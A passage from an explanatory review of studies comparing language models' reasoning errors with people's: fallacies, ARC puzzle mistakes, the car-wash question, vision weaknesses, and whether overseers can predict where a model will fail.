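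Even the more accurate models still resembled people in some ways. DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer reasoning on the questions that people found harder, even within a single category. These questions may also be hard for the model, even if it can work through them. If so, unusually long reasoning might be a useful warning sign, although the study didn't test whether it predicts the model's own errors.

### Switching off parts of a model

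To find out what made some models answer like people, Studdiford and Lupyan intervened on attention heads (which they also call neurons), components that carry information between the words of a text. They wrote three variants of each scenario that changed the right answer, for example by moving a painting from north of Ali to south of Ali. Three other variants changed a detail that shouldn't matter, such as replacing the painting with a mountain.

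They then ran the model on a variant, copied one head's activity from that run into the model's run on the original scenario, and measured how far the answer shifted. The head was mainly sensitive to content if the irrelevant variants shifted the answer more, and to the abstract structure of the problem if the variants with a different right answer did.

When the researchers switched off the content-sensitive heads in Gemma-4-12b, its answers quickly became less like people's. Switching off the structure-sensitive heads reduced the resemblance less than switching off heads at random. The results were similar on average across the 15 models they examined most closely. The researchers conclude that these models give humanlike answers because they match a scenario to familiar patterns, and that people probably do the same.

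The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is fairly good, with one weakness. Switching off the content-sensitive heads also reduced accuracy more, so the models may have become less humanlike partly because they performed worse overall. The researchers couldn't inspect the most accurate models, so the experiment explains the errors of the models that err most like people, but not how the others avoid them.

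### Fallacies that a theory predicts

Suppose that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Sally turns out to have a king. About 60% of people say it follows that Mary has an ace, but it doesn't. John could have a queen and another player a jack, with Sally also holding a king.

According to the theory that Richardson and colleagues tested, people make this mistake by taking a shortcut. They treat the first sentence as a question with two possible answers, and because "Sally has a king" seems to fit the first, they drop the second too early. The theory also exists as a computer program, so the researchers could generate new problems and check that the theory predicted a fallacy for each. They put the problems into invented settings. In one, an alchemist tries to work out whether cosmic dust is "transmuting", a subject on which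 neither people nor models have beliefs that could sway their answers. The models had to say what followed, if anything.

The 38 models gave logically correct answers to 40.6% of the problems on average, with a range of 18.6% to 91.7%. Their Chatbot Arena scores had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.004), which is odd, since stronger models do better on most tests. The scoring may partly explain this. Any conclusion that followed from the premises counted as correct, so a weak model could presumably earn credit by repeating a premise, while a stronger one risked a fallacy by attempting a more interesting conclusion.

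The share of wrong answers that were predicted fallacies did rise with Arena score, but the correlation was modest. At 0.36, it means the score accounts for only about 13% of the variation in that share. For the 19 models with estimates of training compute, the share's correlation with compute was somewhat higher, at 0.49.

Richardson and colleagues also reversed the order of the premises. Order makes no logical difference, but people often avoid a fallacy when the premises are reversed. Depending on the model, reversal turned between 20% and 88% of fallacies into correct answers, and the effect was statistically significant for 27 of the 38 models.

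That result is weaker than it looks. The published test statistics suggest that the researchers counted the fallacies that disappeared without subtracting any new ones caused by reversing the order. A model that answers partly at random would also lose some fallacies if asked the same question again in the same order. Repeating the questions in the original order would have shown how much of the effect came from chance.

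### Wrong answers rebuilt as programs

Both these studies gave people or models problems designed to produce particular errors. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) instead studied whatever wrong answers arose and tried to infer the rule that might have produced each one. They used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. These aren't commonsense questions, but solvers can go wrong in very many ways because they build the answer square by square.

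In one puzzle, every shape turns blue except the odd one out, which turns red. The most common wrong answer was to colour the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third.

To recover such rules, the researchers started with a short computer program that solves the puzzle correctly. They showed a language model this program and one wrong answer that someone had given, and asked it to change a few lines so that the program would produce that answer. Each edited program was a guess about the person's reasoning. The researchers ran it and kept it only if its output matched the wrong answer, allowing for a mismatched square or two on larger grids.

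The method accounted for 49% of the wrong answers from 1,387 people and 51% to 63% of those from two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers ran GPT-OSS at three levels of reasoning effort, which control how much it writes before answering.

People's wrong answers tended to come from rules that were too simple. On the puzzles with human-written solutions, the programs behind their errors were 19% shorter than the correct ones. The editing procedure can shorten a program but can't lengthen it, so the researchers also applied it to correct answers, where it shortened programs by only 5%. Models oversimplified too, and did so more when they were less accurate:

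| Model and effort | Puzzles solved | How much shorter the error programs were than those for correct answers | Errors from using the wrong feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 11.9% | 63.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high | 72.3% | 18.6% | 61.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium | 51.0% | 23.3% | 49.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low | 25.0% | 29.3% | 42.6% |

People solved about 60% of the puzzles on a first attempt. Their most common error, at about 45%, was also to use the wrong feature, such as a shape's position when its rarity mattered.

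People and models differed more in how they handled the order of the examples. When a person's mistaken rule fitted only some examples, it was more than twice as likely to fit the first ones as the last ones (41% against 17% on the puzzles with human-written solutions). People may settle on a rule early and stop checking, although puzzle designers may also tend to put the simplest examples first. Among the models, only GPT-OSS at high effort showed the same pattern, though weaker (36% against 22%). At medium effort, its mistaken rules fitted the last examples more often.

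Finally, the researchers trained simple statistical classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors by the operations in the rebuilt programs. A classifier's score is the chance that it picks out the machine error when given one human and one machine error on the same puzzle, so guessing would score 0.5. The classifiers scored 0.65 to 0.69 overall, and 0.68 to 0.77 when the machine errors came from GPT-OSS at low or medium effort. For Qwen and for GPT-OSS at high effort, they scored 0.57 to 0.63, which wasn't reliably better than guessing.

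The errors of the two stronger configurations may therefore look quite human, but the classifiers were crude. They mostly counted operations, and they had fewer errors to learn from in the stronger configurations. Even so, models were two to three times as likely as people to add some arithmetic, while people more often skipped a drawing or colouring step. The comparison also leaves out about half of all errors. Any error that no small edit to the correct program could reproduce is among those left out, and such errors may be the strangest.

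### Why the errors might be alike

The simplest explanation for humanlike errors is that models learn bad reasoning from people's writing. Koralus (2023), in *Humans in Humans Out*, suggests a subtler version, in which the same habits of thought produce people's good and bad reasoning. A model could then learn the habits from good examples and make the bad inferences without having seen them. This would help explain why models commit predicted fallacies about cosmic dust, which they are very unlikely to have copied.

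People and models may instead learn similar shortcuts because the shortcuts usually work. Most believable conclusions are true, and most stories that mention a stove involve cooking. Lampinen and colleagues point out that relying on content helps people reason about familiar situations and helps a model predict ordinary text, so both might develop the habit without models copying it from people. The experiment with attention heads is consistent with both explanations, because a model that had learned the shortcut from human mistakes would presumably also store it in content-sensitive heads. A much better test would be to change the training text and see whether the effects persist, as Lampinen and colleagues suggest.

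LeGris and colleagues favour limited effort as the explanation. Finding a rule that fits every example takes work, so people and models may settle for one that seems good enough, which psychologists call satisficing. Unlike the other explanations, this one has support from experiments that varied the supposed cause within the same model. GPT-OSS simplified less when it reasoned for longer. In *DERELAB* (2026), models showed confirmation bias, a tendency to hold on to an earlier conclusion despite new evidence, in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Extended reasoning suppressed this bias in Qwen3-32B. People show a similar pattern on the Wason task. In an experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, only the slowest 15% of participants, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on the realistic rules.

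Limited effort can't fully explain why models err like people, though. The classifiers distinguished GPT-OSS's errors from people's more easily at low and medium effort than at high effort, even though it simplified most at low effort. Saving effort seems to push both people and models towards simpler rules, but something else must determine which simple rule they choose. Familiar patterns, whether copied or learned separately, could plausibly explain that choice.

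Letting a model reason for longer should reduce errors due to limited effort, but errors that come from a learned pattern might remain, and an overseer would then see a longer and more convincing argument for them.

### Whether stronger models err more like people

Researchers have disagreed since at least 2023 about whether newer language models make more humanlike reasoning errors. Koralus (2023) reported that the rate of humanlike fallacies rose from 18% for GPT-3 to 33% for GPT-3.5 and 34% for GPT-4. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, found the opposite. They used questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. GPT-3 made errors much like people's on such questions,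 while ChatGPT and GPT-4 mostly avoided them.

The more recent studies seem to conflict in the same way:

| Study | Measure of resemblance | Result for stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Studdiford and Lupyan | Match with human accuracy, question by question | The most accurate models matched people less well |
| Richardson and colleagues | Share of wrong answers that are predicted fallacies | The share tended to be larger |
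| LeGris and colleagues | How well classifiers tell human and machine errors apart | Their errors were harder to tell apart from people's |

These results are compatible because the first measure includes the questions a model gets right, while the other two cover only its wrong answers. A model that stops making most human mistakes becomes less like people overall, even if its few remaining errors look more human. In the puzzle results, the errors of Qwen and of GPT-OSS at high effort were the hardest to tell from people's, but puzzle difficulty for these models correlated only weakly with difficulty for people (0.30 to 0.34 across all configurations). The correlations between configurations were much higher, at 0.49 to 0.82.

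Whether models reason like people also depends on the kind of question. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou et al., 2026) compared 313 people with 25 models on sentences such as "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50". When told that Paul had not mowed the lawn, people concluded in more than 88% of cases that he didn't get the money. This doesn't strictly follow, because he could have got it for some other reason. Twelve of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, kept to the strict reading. Eight others, including the older Llama 3.3, read "if" as "only if", as people did. But they did the same with "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", where 57% of people's answers were that the pizza was there even if John wasn't hungry.

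The strict models reasoned correctly but missed what a speaker would normally mean. Reading literally would help a model with the soup question, where the right answer requires ignoring the suggestion that Ali is cooking. Some of the gap between people and the most accurate models may therefore come from how literally they read, and a literal reader will do better than people on some questions and worse on others.

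None of these studies includes a leading model from late 2026, and the best models now solve nearly all of the ARC puzzles that LeGris and colleagues used. On present evidence, an overseer should expect a stronger model to make fewer of the mistakes people make, and shouldn't use how hard people find a problem to predict whether the model will fail on it. When the model does fail, it may still give a wrong answer that a person could easily have given.

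## Errors that people would not make

In February 2026 a question about a car wash spread on social media. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. All four chatbots in the original post recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up test of 53 models, only five of which reliably answered correctly.

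Schneier and Sanders argued in January 2025 that AI systems' mistakes differ from ours more in their weirdness than in their frequency or severity. Human mistakes tend to cluster at the edges of what someone knows, so one calculus mistake suggests there will be others. People who are bad at calculus also often say "I don't know" when asked about it. According to Schneier and Sanders, language models' mistakes neither cluster this way nor come with admissions of ignorance. A model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to claim that cabbages eat goats, a mistake hardly any adult would make, and it will sound as confident as it does when it is right.

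If language models make errors that people would not, many ordinary safeguards won't work well on them. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make more mistakes after doing one task for too long, but a model doesn't get tired. A manager who checks a new accountant's work mainly where the tax rules are complicated expects most of the mistakes to be there. With a model, the manager would have to check the simple sums just as closely.

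Schneier and Sanders suggest either training models to make more humanlike mistakes or inventing new safeguards. One such safeguard is to ask a model the same question several times in slightly different ways and combine the answers, a process few people would tolerate. They also concede that people share some of the models' odd behavior, since the wording of an opinion poll can change people's answers too.

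### Sixteen right answers in a row

The best evidence on these claims comes from *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of 18 models that Kelly and colleagues at Google published in November 2026. It has 136 families of prompts, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or the layout of a picture but require the same skill. In one family, every picture contains coloured lettering, and models must name, for example, the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign or the colours of all the vowels in a phrase.

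The study's stricter measure requires 16 right answers, four for each prompt. The researchers estimated it from six attempts per prompt. If a model gets *c* of the six right, the chance that four attempts picked at random are all right is:

(number of ways to pick 4 from *c*) / (number of ways to pick 4 from 6)

The family's score is the product of this figure across the four prompts. If a model makes one mistake in its 24 attempts at a family, its ordinary accuracy is 96%. Its score is only 33%, because just five of the 15 ways to pick four of the six attempts at the prompt with the mistake avoid it.

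The top five models each got at least 96% of single attempts right but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% on single attempts and 63.0% on the stricter measure. The stricter measure matters most for automated work, where a model may repeat an easy step thousands of times unsupervised.

People did not have to meet the same standard. Four people answered each original prompt once, without a calculator or other tools, and were right 91% of the time on the prompts kept for the final test. The best models were therefore more accurate than a typical person on a single attempt, even though their failures look more absurd.

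These scores are also evidence against purely random errors. If a model got 97% of attempts right and its errors fell at random, it would get 16 in a row right only about 61% of the time. The top five did much better than that because their errors were concentrated on a few prompts.

### Where the errors cluster

Misreading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, but that figure overstates the clustering a little because 58% of the prompts include an image. The models' accuracy also varied widely by topic, from 98% on maths and symbol manipulation to 83% on vision. Their error rate was therefore about eight times as high on vision, so the errors are unlikely to be spread evenly across topics.

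*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger weakness in vision. It contains 522 questions about pictures and videos that people can answer at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones, or why someone has stopped running after a bus. People got 93.1% right, while the best model, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%. Reviewers kept only questions whose answers they all agreed on, which probably raised the human score but can't explain most of the 40-point gap. The same model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement. Researchers often call this uneven pattern of ability "jagged".

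Errors on text questions also cluster by type. Li and colleagues gave 14 models everyday questions with a hidden obstacle. The models scored 61.5% on average when the obstacle was that something had to be present, as a car must be at a car wash. They averaged 82% to 93% on other kinds of obstacle, such as a shop that doesn't offer the service.

Within a narrow topic, though, Schneier and Sanders are closer to the truth. In Kelly and colleagues' test, a model that failed one prompt was only slightly more likely to fail the other three in the family. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had just one failed prompt. A model that miscounts the keys in one picture may well count them correctly in the next, whereas a pupil who can't do one calculus problem will probably struggle with a near copy of it.

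Models from different companies often failed the same prompt, so even these failures weren't random. In one family of four prompts about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. It accounted for 78 failed attempts, compared with 11 for the other three prompts combined. The researchers had checked the family and found its logic consistent and its answers clear, so the difficulty wasn't obvious even to people looking for problems. An overseer can therefore learn which kinds of task to check, but will have trouble guessing which items of that kind the model will get wrong.

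Asking GPT-6.2 Astra the same question again would hardly help, because when it was wrong, it was nearly always wrong every time. It had a 97.9% chance of getting a prompt right at least once in four attempts and a 97.5% chance of getting it right all four times. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall on the 16-attempt measure came from prompts that a model failed on all six attempts.

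Rewording the question might work better, since models usually got the other prompts in the family right. But those prompts can have different answers, so the study doesn't directly test whether rewording corrects an error.

### Whether a wrong answer comes with a warning

Kelly and colleagues also used a language model to look for signs of doubt in wrong answers. Anthropic's models hedged or offered alternatives on 39% of the prompts they failed, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. A second model, used as a check, found less hedging, but the order of the companies was the same. Only 4% of wrong responses gave no definite answer.

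Schneier and Sanders are therefore mostly right that models don't signal their mistakes. Hedging by Anthropic's models might be a useful warning, but only if the models hedge less when they are right. The researchers didn't examine correct answers, so their results don't show whether this is the case.

People also give less warning of their commonsense errors than the calculus example suggests. Most people know that they don't know calculus, but a commonsense question feels easy even to people who get it wrong. When the 20 people in Guo and colleagues' study said how confident they were in each answer, they were unsure about only 63 of the 522 questions. The published accuracies imply that they were sure about roughly three quarters of the questions they got wrong.

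An overseer who reads only the end of a reply can miss a warning or a correct result that the model gave earlier. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 1,145 impossible requests, such as moving water with a slotted spoon, and added numbers that invited a calculation. Some replies pointed out the problem and then produced a plan anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 86% of the cases where it recognised the problem. Kelly and colleagues found that in 42 of 132 mistakes on simple text procedures, the model worked out the right result but then wrote a different final answer.

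### Easy for people and hard for models

Human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64 across Kelly and colleagues' 19 kinds of question. Taken at face value, this would mean that overseers should look for errors in the work they find easiest.

However, the way the researchers chose the questions probably made the correlation more negative. They kept a question only if at least one of five models failed it in four attempts and the failure looked absurd for such a capable system. A failure looks absurd when people find the question easy. This rule excludes questions that are easy for both people and models, along with many that are hard for both. Including those questions would raise the correlation.

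The two accuracies also come from different sets of questions. People answered all 315 candidate questions, while the 18 models answered only those that passed later checks. The five models used to select the questions also answered all 315 and, like the 18, did best on maths and worst on vision, the reverse of people. The different question sets are therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the selection rule still might.

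Two tests of narrower skills suggest that people and models mostly struggle with the same things. *The Shared Word* uses Dutch word puzzles, and *CogToM* (2026) covers reasoning about other people's minds. On most CogToM tasks, models' accuracy was close to the rate at which two experts agreed on the answer. The exceptions included some perception tasks on which the experts always agreed but the models scored below 30%. The evidence therefore fits a general overlap in difficulty better than a general reversal, though in some areas models do far worse than people would expect.

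### Tokens and letters

Researchers have proposed several causes for these errors, and the best known is the splitting of text into tokens. In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) tested this explanation by asking seven models, including GPT-4o, about the letters in a large sample of words.

When models counted how often a letter appears in a word, their accuracy barely correlated with the number of tokens in the word (−0.05 on average). It correlated more strongly with the number of times the letter appeared (−0.31) and the length of the word (−0.21).

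Tokens mattered more when the models had to find a letter's position, such as the first "e" in "cheese". The models did worse when the letter was inside a longer token (−0.23). GPT-4o counted a given letter correctly 89% of the time but found its first occurrence only 65% of the time. Tokenization therefore seems to interfere more with locating letters than with counting them, at least in these older models.

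Other errors with letters have no clear explanation yet. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) describes word puzzles in which models missed words like "data" and "papa" more than 92% of the time. People find these words easily, and the models clearly have them in their vocabulary.

### Pictures turned into something like words

Someone looking for the missing piece of a jigsaw can compare the shapes directly. *BabyVision* (2026) argues that models instead compress a picture into something closer to a verbal description, which loses small differences in a curve or an edge. As a result, a model may fail to distinguish two pieces that a child could tell apart.

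This explanation comes from examining failures, not from an experiment that isolates the cause, but Kelly and colleagues' results fit it. When they reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score on the 16-attempt measure fell by 42 percentage points on maths and symbol tasks but only 3 points on vision. If the model is already missing a visual detail when it starts reasoning, more reasoning can't recover it.

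Visual errors can also look ordinary. In 173 of the 303 counting errors that Kelly and colleagues classified, the model was off by one. An answer of 11 keys instead of 12 doesn't look strange, and an overseer would have to count the keys to catch the error.

### Familiar wordings and familiar answers

A language model learns to predict text, so it gets more practice with tasks and answers that are common in that text. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) shows the effect with simple ciphers. Rot-13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, is common online, while rot-2, which moves each letter two places, is rare. A person decoding by hand would probably find rot-2 at least as easy, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much better on rot-13.

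Accuracy also depends on how likely the answer is as a piece of text. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, decoded 92% of messages correctly when the answer was likely and 47% when it was unlikely, according to *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024).

Riddles show how this leads to errors that people rarely make. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is the name of his horse. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (*The Riddle Riddle*, 2026) changed the second "Friday" to "Monday", which removes the trick. They also removed the trick from 29 other riddles, then gave both versions to nine models and 100 people.

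| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% right | 50.7% right |
| People | 50.5% right | 80.5% right |

In about nine out of ten of their errors on the altered riddles, the models answered as if there were a trick when there wasn't. They were also more likely to fail an altered riddle if they had memorised the original. People tended to make the opposite mistake and take the real riddles too literally. The models answered without extended reasoning, which may have made the effect larger. Gemini 3.1 Pro was much less affected than the others.

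The same thing happens in probability. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) found in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* that eight models got 96% of standard exercises right but only 59% of counterintuitive ones. Many people would fail the counterintuitive exercises too. But the models' performance dropped by more than 20% when the researchers disguised the usual wording of a problem, which suggests that the models were relying partly on having seen it before.

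Familiarity probably explains the car wash error as well. People usually walk to places 50 metres away, so "walk" is the likely answer to most questions of this form. Li and colleagues varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven open models preferred walking to driving. A model that took into account that the car has to get to the car wash would prefer driving at every distance, but each model's preference changed with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, only shifted towards driving. Six of the seven answered "walk" for a nearby car wash and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

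These models don't necessarily lack the relevant knowledge. When Wu and colleagues removed the surrounding task and asked about the obstacle alone, models that had noticed it but gone ahead anyway could often give the correct fact. People would not give the wrong answer about the car wash, but they also fail to use knowledge they have. For example, people who agree that all ducks lay eggs tend to know that male ducks don't.

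### What remains in text

Most of these text-only failures come from models that are no longer the best available. The newest models that Li and colleagues tested included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest that Wu and colleagues tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The best model in Wu and colleagues' tests avoided the trap in only 54.8% of requests, but the researchers had selected requests that made a model fail, so that figure is weak evidence of how often models fail in everyday use.

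Results on SimpleBench, a text-only test of everyday reasoning and trick questions, suggest that language models had almost caught up with people by mid-2026. The top listed model, Claude Fable, scored 81.9%, compared with 83.7% for people. The human figure comes from nine people who answered only some of the 213 questions, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, so the difference is too small to mean much.

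Kelly and colleagues' study is the best guide to late-2026 models. The top nine models scored 83% to 97% on the text-only families, using the 16-attempt measure. The clearest remaining commonsense failure is answering the familiar version of a question, such as giving the textbook answer to a riddle whose key detail has changed. These errors and accepting a false premise together made up 8% of all wrong answers. Accepting a false premise isn't especially unlike human error, though, since three of four people named a real treaty when the researchers asked about an event that never happened.

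The smallest models made most of the mistakes in simple text procedures, such as reordering a list. Larger models can also become unreliable on such work if they reason less. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra's score on maths and symbol tasks fell from 98% to 57%, while its score on reasoning and language stayed at 89%. Only four of the 136 families specifically test commonsense and physical reasoning, which is too few to estimate how often the best models still make errors of this kind.

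A new model that answers "drive" to the car wash question may still have the underlying problem. Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of scenarios in which a small change removes the hidden obstacle and reverses the right answer. Claude Opus 4.6 was right every time the obstacle was present, but it still chose the more cautious option 18% of the time when the obstacle was removed. GPT-5.4 did so 31% of the time, and people 10%. Testers should therefore also ask whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card, because a model that has only learned to say "drive" will get that wrong.

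## Can overseers predict where a model will fail?

Few people who rely on a language model have seen its error profile, so they have to use the answers they have seen to guess which new questions it will get wrong. Because the accuracy of these guesses depends on the person as well as the model, researchers have to test both.

### How a prediction test works

A prediction test has four steps:

1. Show people some of the system's behaviour, such as 20 questions with its answers, each marked right or wrong.
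2. Give them new questions and ask how likely the system is to answer each one correctly.
3. Compare these forecasts with what the system actually does.
4. Have people make the same forecasts about a human.

The fourth step matters because a score of 60% alone doesn't show whether the system is hard to predict or only the task is. The human and the system should also be about equally accurate, since anything that nearly always succeeds is easy to predict.

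Overall accuracy is a misleading score for these predictions when failures are rare. If a model gets 97% of questions right, someone who always predicts success will be correct 97% of the time without predicting a single failure. Testers should therefore report how many of the failures people predicted and how many of the successes they mistook for failures. Asking for probabilities also helps, because someone may expect the model to get every question right and still know which ones it is most likely to get wrong.

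### Spacecraft landings

In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) asked 119 students to predict whether a spacecraft in a video game would land safely between two flags. The sessions took place in June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out.

The students first played 30 rounds themselves and landed about one time in ten. They then watched the first half to three quarters of 40 recorded landing attempts, 20 by an AI and 20 by a trained human operator, and predicted how each would end. The researchers had chosen the recordings so that both pilots succeeded equally often. Only some of the students knew who was flying.

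| Pilot | Did students know who was flying? | Successes predicted correctly | Failures predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Yes | 61.6% | 54.2% |
| Human | Yes | 69.8% | 65.9% |
| AI | No | 58.6% | 57.5% |
| Human | No | 65.6% | 66.2% |

Students predicted the human pilot better than the AI even when they didn't know which was which, so the gap probably came from how the AI flew and not from the students' ideas about AI. People usually tried to steady the craft in the centre of the screen and then bring it down. The AI tended to head outside the flags first and then slide along the ground to the pad.

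The students did not notice the gap. They estimated that they had got about the same number of predictions right for each pilot. Those who were better at landing the craft themselves were more confident in their predictions but no more accurate.

Their predictions about the AI were also nearly useless. Six in ten landings succeeded, so always answering "success" would have been right 60% of the time. The students who knew that the AI was flying were right about 59% of its landings, compared with 68% of the human's. (They got no feedback during the test, so they couldn't have learned how often the landings succeeded.)

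Weak predictions are even less useful when failures are rare. Suppose a language model gives 1,000 answers, 30 of them wrong, and an overseer predicts its errors at the same rates as these students did for the AI. The overseer would flag about 16 of the errors, along with about 372 correct answers. An overseer who checked 388 answers at random would find about 12 errors.

The study is only loosely relevant to language models. Its AI was a neural network that had learned one game by trial and error, and the students could watch each attempt, whereas an overseer often sees only the question. A failed landing also can't be a humanlike error in the way that calling a whale a fish is. Two of the study's lessons probably still apply to language models. A system with unfamiliar methods can be harder to predict than a person who succeeds just as often, and people may not realise this.

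### What one answer says about another

Anyone who tries a chatbot on a few questions has to generalise from them. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use the term "human generalization function" for how a person's belief that a model will get one question right changes after they see its answer to another. For example, someone who sees a model solve a college physics problem may expect it to manage elementary maths but conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature.

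To measure this, the researchers asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them the model's answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles. For most random pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change people's estimates for the other, so the researchers used a program to find pairs where a change was more likely.

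People's reactions were partly predictable. The researchers trained BERT, a small model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, BERT picked the one that did about 81% of the time. GPT-4, given ten examples, did so 64% of the time. BERT also predicted that wrong answers would change people's beliefs more often than right ones.

These generalisations often fail because people expect a model's abilities to go together as a person's would. In one case, people became more confident that Llama-2-70B could solve a basic arithmetic problem after it correctly worked out an economic quantity, but it got the arithmetic wrong.

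### How a stronger model can do worse

A model's performance in practice depends on which questions people give it. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that never make mistakes in arithmetic. The weaker one can do nothing else. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first.

Suppose a user correctly concludes that the weaker model is good only for arithmetic and gives it 100 arithmetic questions, all of which it answers correctly. The user then sees the stronger model solve a hard calculus problem, assumes that it can do all mathematics, and gives it 100 questions of each of three types. The stronger model can do everything the weaker one can and more, but it gets 200 answers right and 100 wrong. Whether the user is worse off with the stronger model depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

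Vafa and colleagues prove that this can happen with almost any pair of models in which one can do everything the other can. They also looked for signs of it in eight real models, none newer than 2023, using BERT's estimates of what people would believe rather than the choices of actual users. A model scored higher when estimated confidence was high for answers that turned out right and low for answers that turned out wrong. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.569. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, as it might for someone giving medical advice, GPT-4 had the lowest score.

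That reversal is weak evidence, because GPT-4's score of 0.379 was close to the top score of 0.392, from a small model called Alpaca, and the researchers sampled only 500 pairs of questions. The low scores of all eight models are more worrying. Wrong answers are weighted so heavily that the score depends almost entirely on them, and scores this low imply that people would typically have given a model about a 60% chance of correctly answering the questions it went on to fail.

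### Human projection

One reason for such mistakes is that people expect a model to struggle where a person would. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) call this human projection in *Human Learning about AI*. To test it, they gave 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test to adults online and to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. They defined a problem's human difficulty as the percentage of people who got it wrong.

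ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems and people solved 67%. But ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, so knowing how hard a problem was for people didn't help predict whether ChatGPT would solve it.

The researchers then asked 911 people to estimate ChatGPT's chance of solving particular problems, and another 222 to estimate a randomly chosen person's chance. All participants tried the problems themselves first, and they earned a bonus for accurate estimates.

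| Who they were forecasting | Change in estimated chance of success per 10 points of human difficulty | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| A person | −6.5 points | −10 points |
| ChatGPT | −3.2 points | Close to 0 |

Dreyfuss and Raux report that people expected success rates to fall as problems got harder, with a slope of −0.65 for other people and −0.32 for ChatGPT. The actual slope for people is −1 by definition, because difficulty is the share of people who fail. So people underestimated how much difficulty matters to other people and assumed that it matters to ChatGPT when it didn't. They gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance of success on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest.

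People may almost fully expect ChatGPT to find the same problems hard as humans do, while also thinking that machines are better at maths. That optimism could explain why the slope was smaller for ChatGPT than for a person, because the most optimistic tenth of those forecasting a person had a slope of −0.35, almost the same as the slope for ChatGPT. The smaller slope therefore may not mean that people only half believed ChatGPT would find the same problems hard.

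People estimated ChatGPT's accuracy at 80% on average across all the problems, very close to the true figure. They knew roughly how often it would fail but not on which problems. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) makes the general point that a model can be very good on average and still hard to use if people can't tell where it is reliable.

Projection also affects what people learn from seeing an answer. A person who fails an easy maths problem is probably bad at maths, while failing a hard one is much weaker evidence of that. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants reasoned this way about ChatGPT too. A failure on an easy problem lowered their expectations more than a failure on a hard one, and a success on a hard problem raised them more than a success on an easy one. Because ChatGPT's failures were unrelated to how hard the problems were for humans, participants gave too much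 weight to which problem it had failed.

### When projection works

Expecting a model to fail where people struggle is a mistake only if what people find hard doesn't predict the model's errors. How well it predicts them depends on the model and the questions. This approach would have worked fairly well for Gemma-4-12b on Studdiford and Lupyan's everyday scenarios, less well for GPT-5.2, and badly on Kelly and colleagues' questions.

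In *SciPredict* (2026), models tried to predict the results of scientific experiments, and human experts rated how difficult and how feasible it was to predict each result. The models did better on the questions that the experts rated easier and more feasible. The experts' ratings were a better guide to the models' accuracy than the models' own ratings.

The experts in *SciPredict* had useful intuitions about where models would fail, which makes it hard to accept the broadest version of the case against human intuition. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that our intuitions about how an AI system's behaviour will carry over from one task to another are far off, because the systems lack some of the abilities behind human performance, such as noticing that a strategy isn't working. That claim may be true of many tasks.

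### Loss of trust after unreasonable errors

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested how people react to more and less humanlike errors. They used Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website that matches each question to an answer from a human-checked bank. When Dewey fails, it usually gives a sensible answer to a different question.

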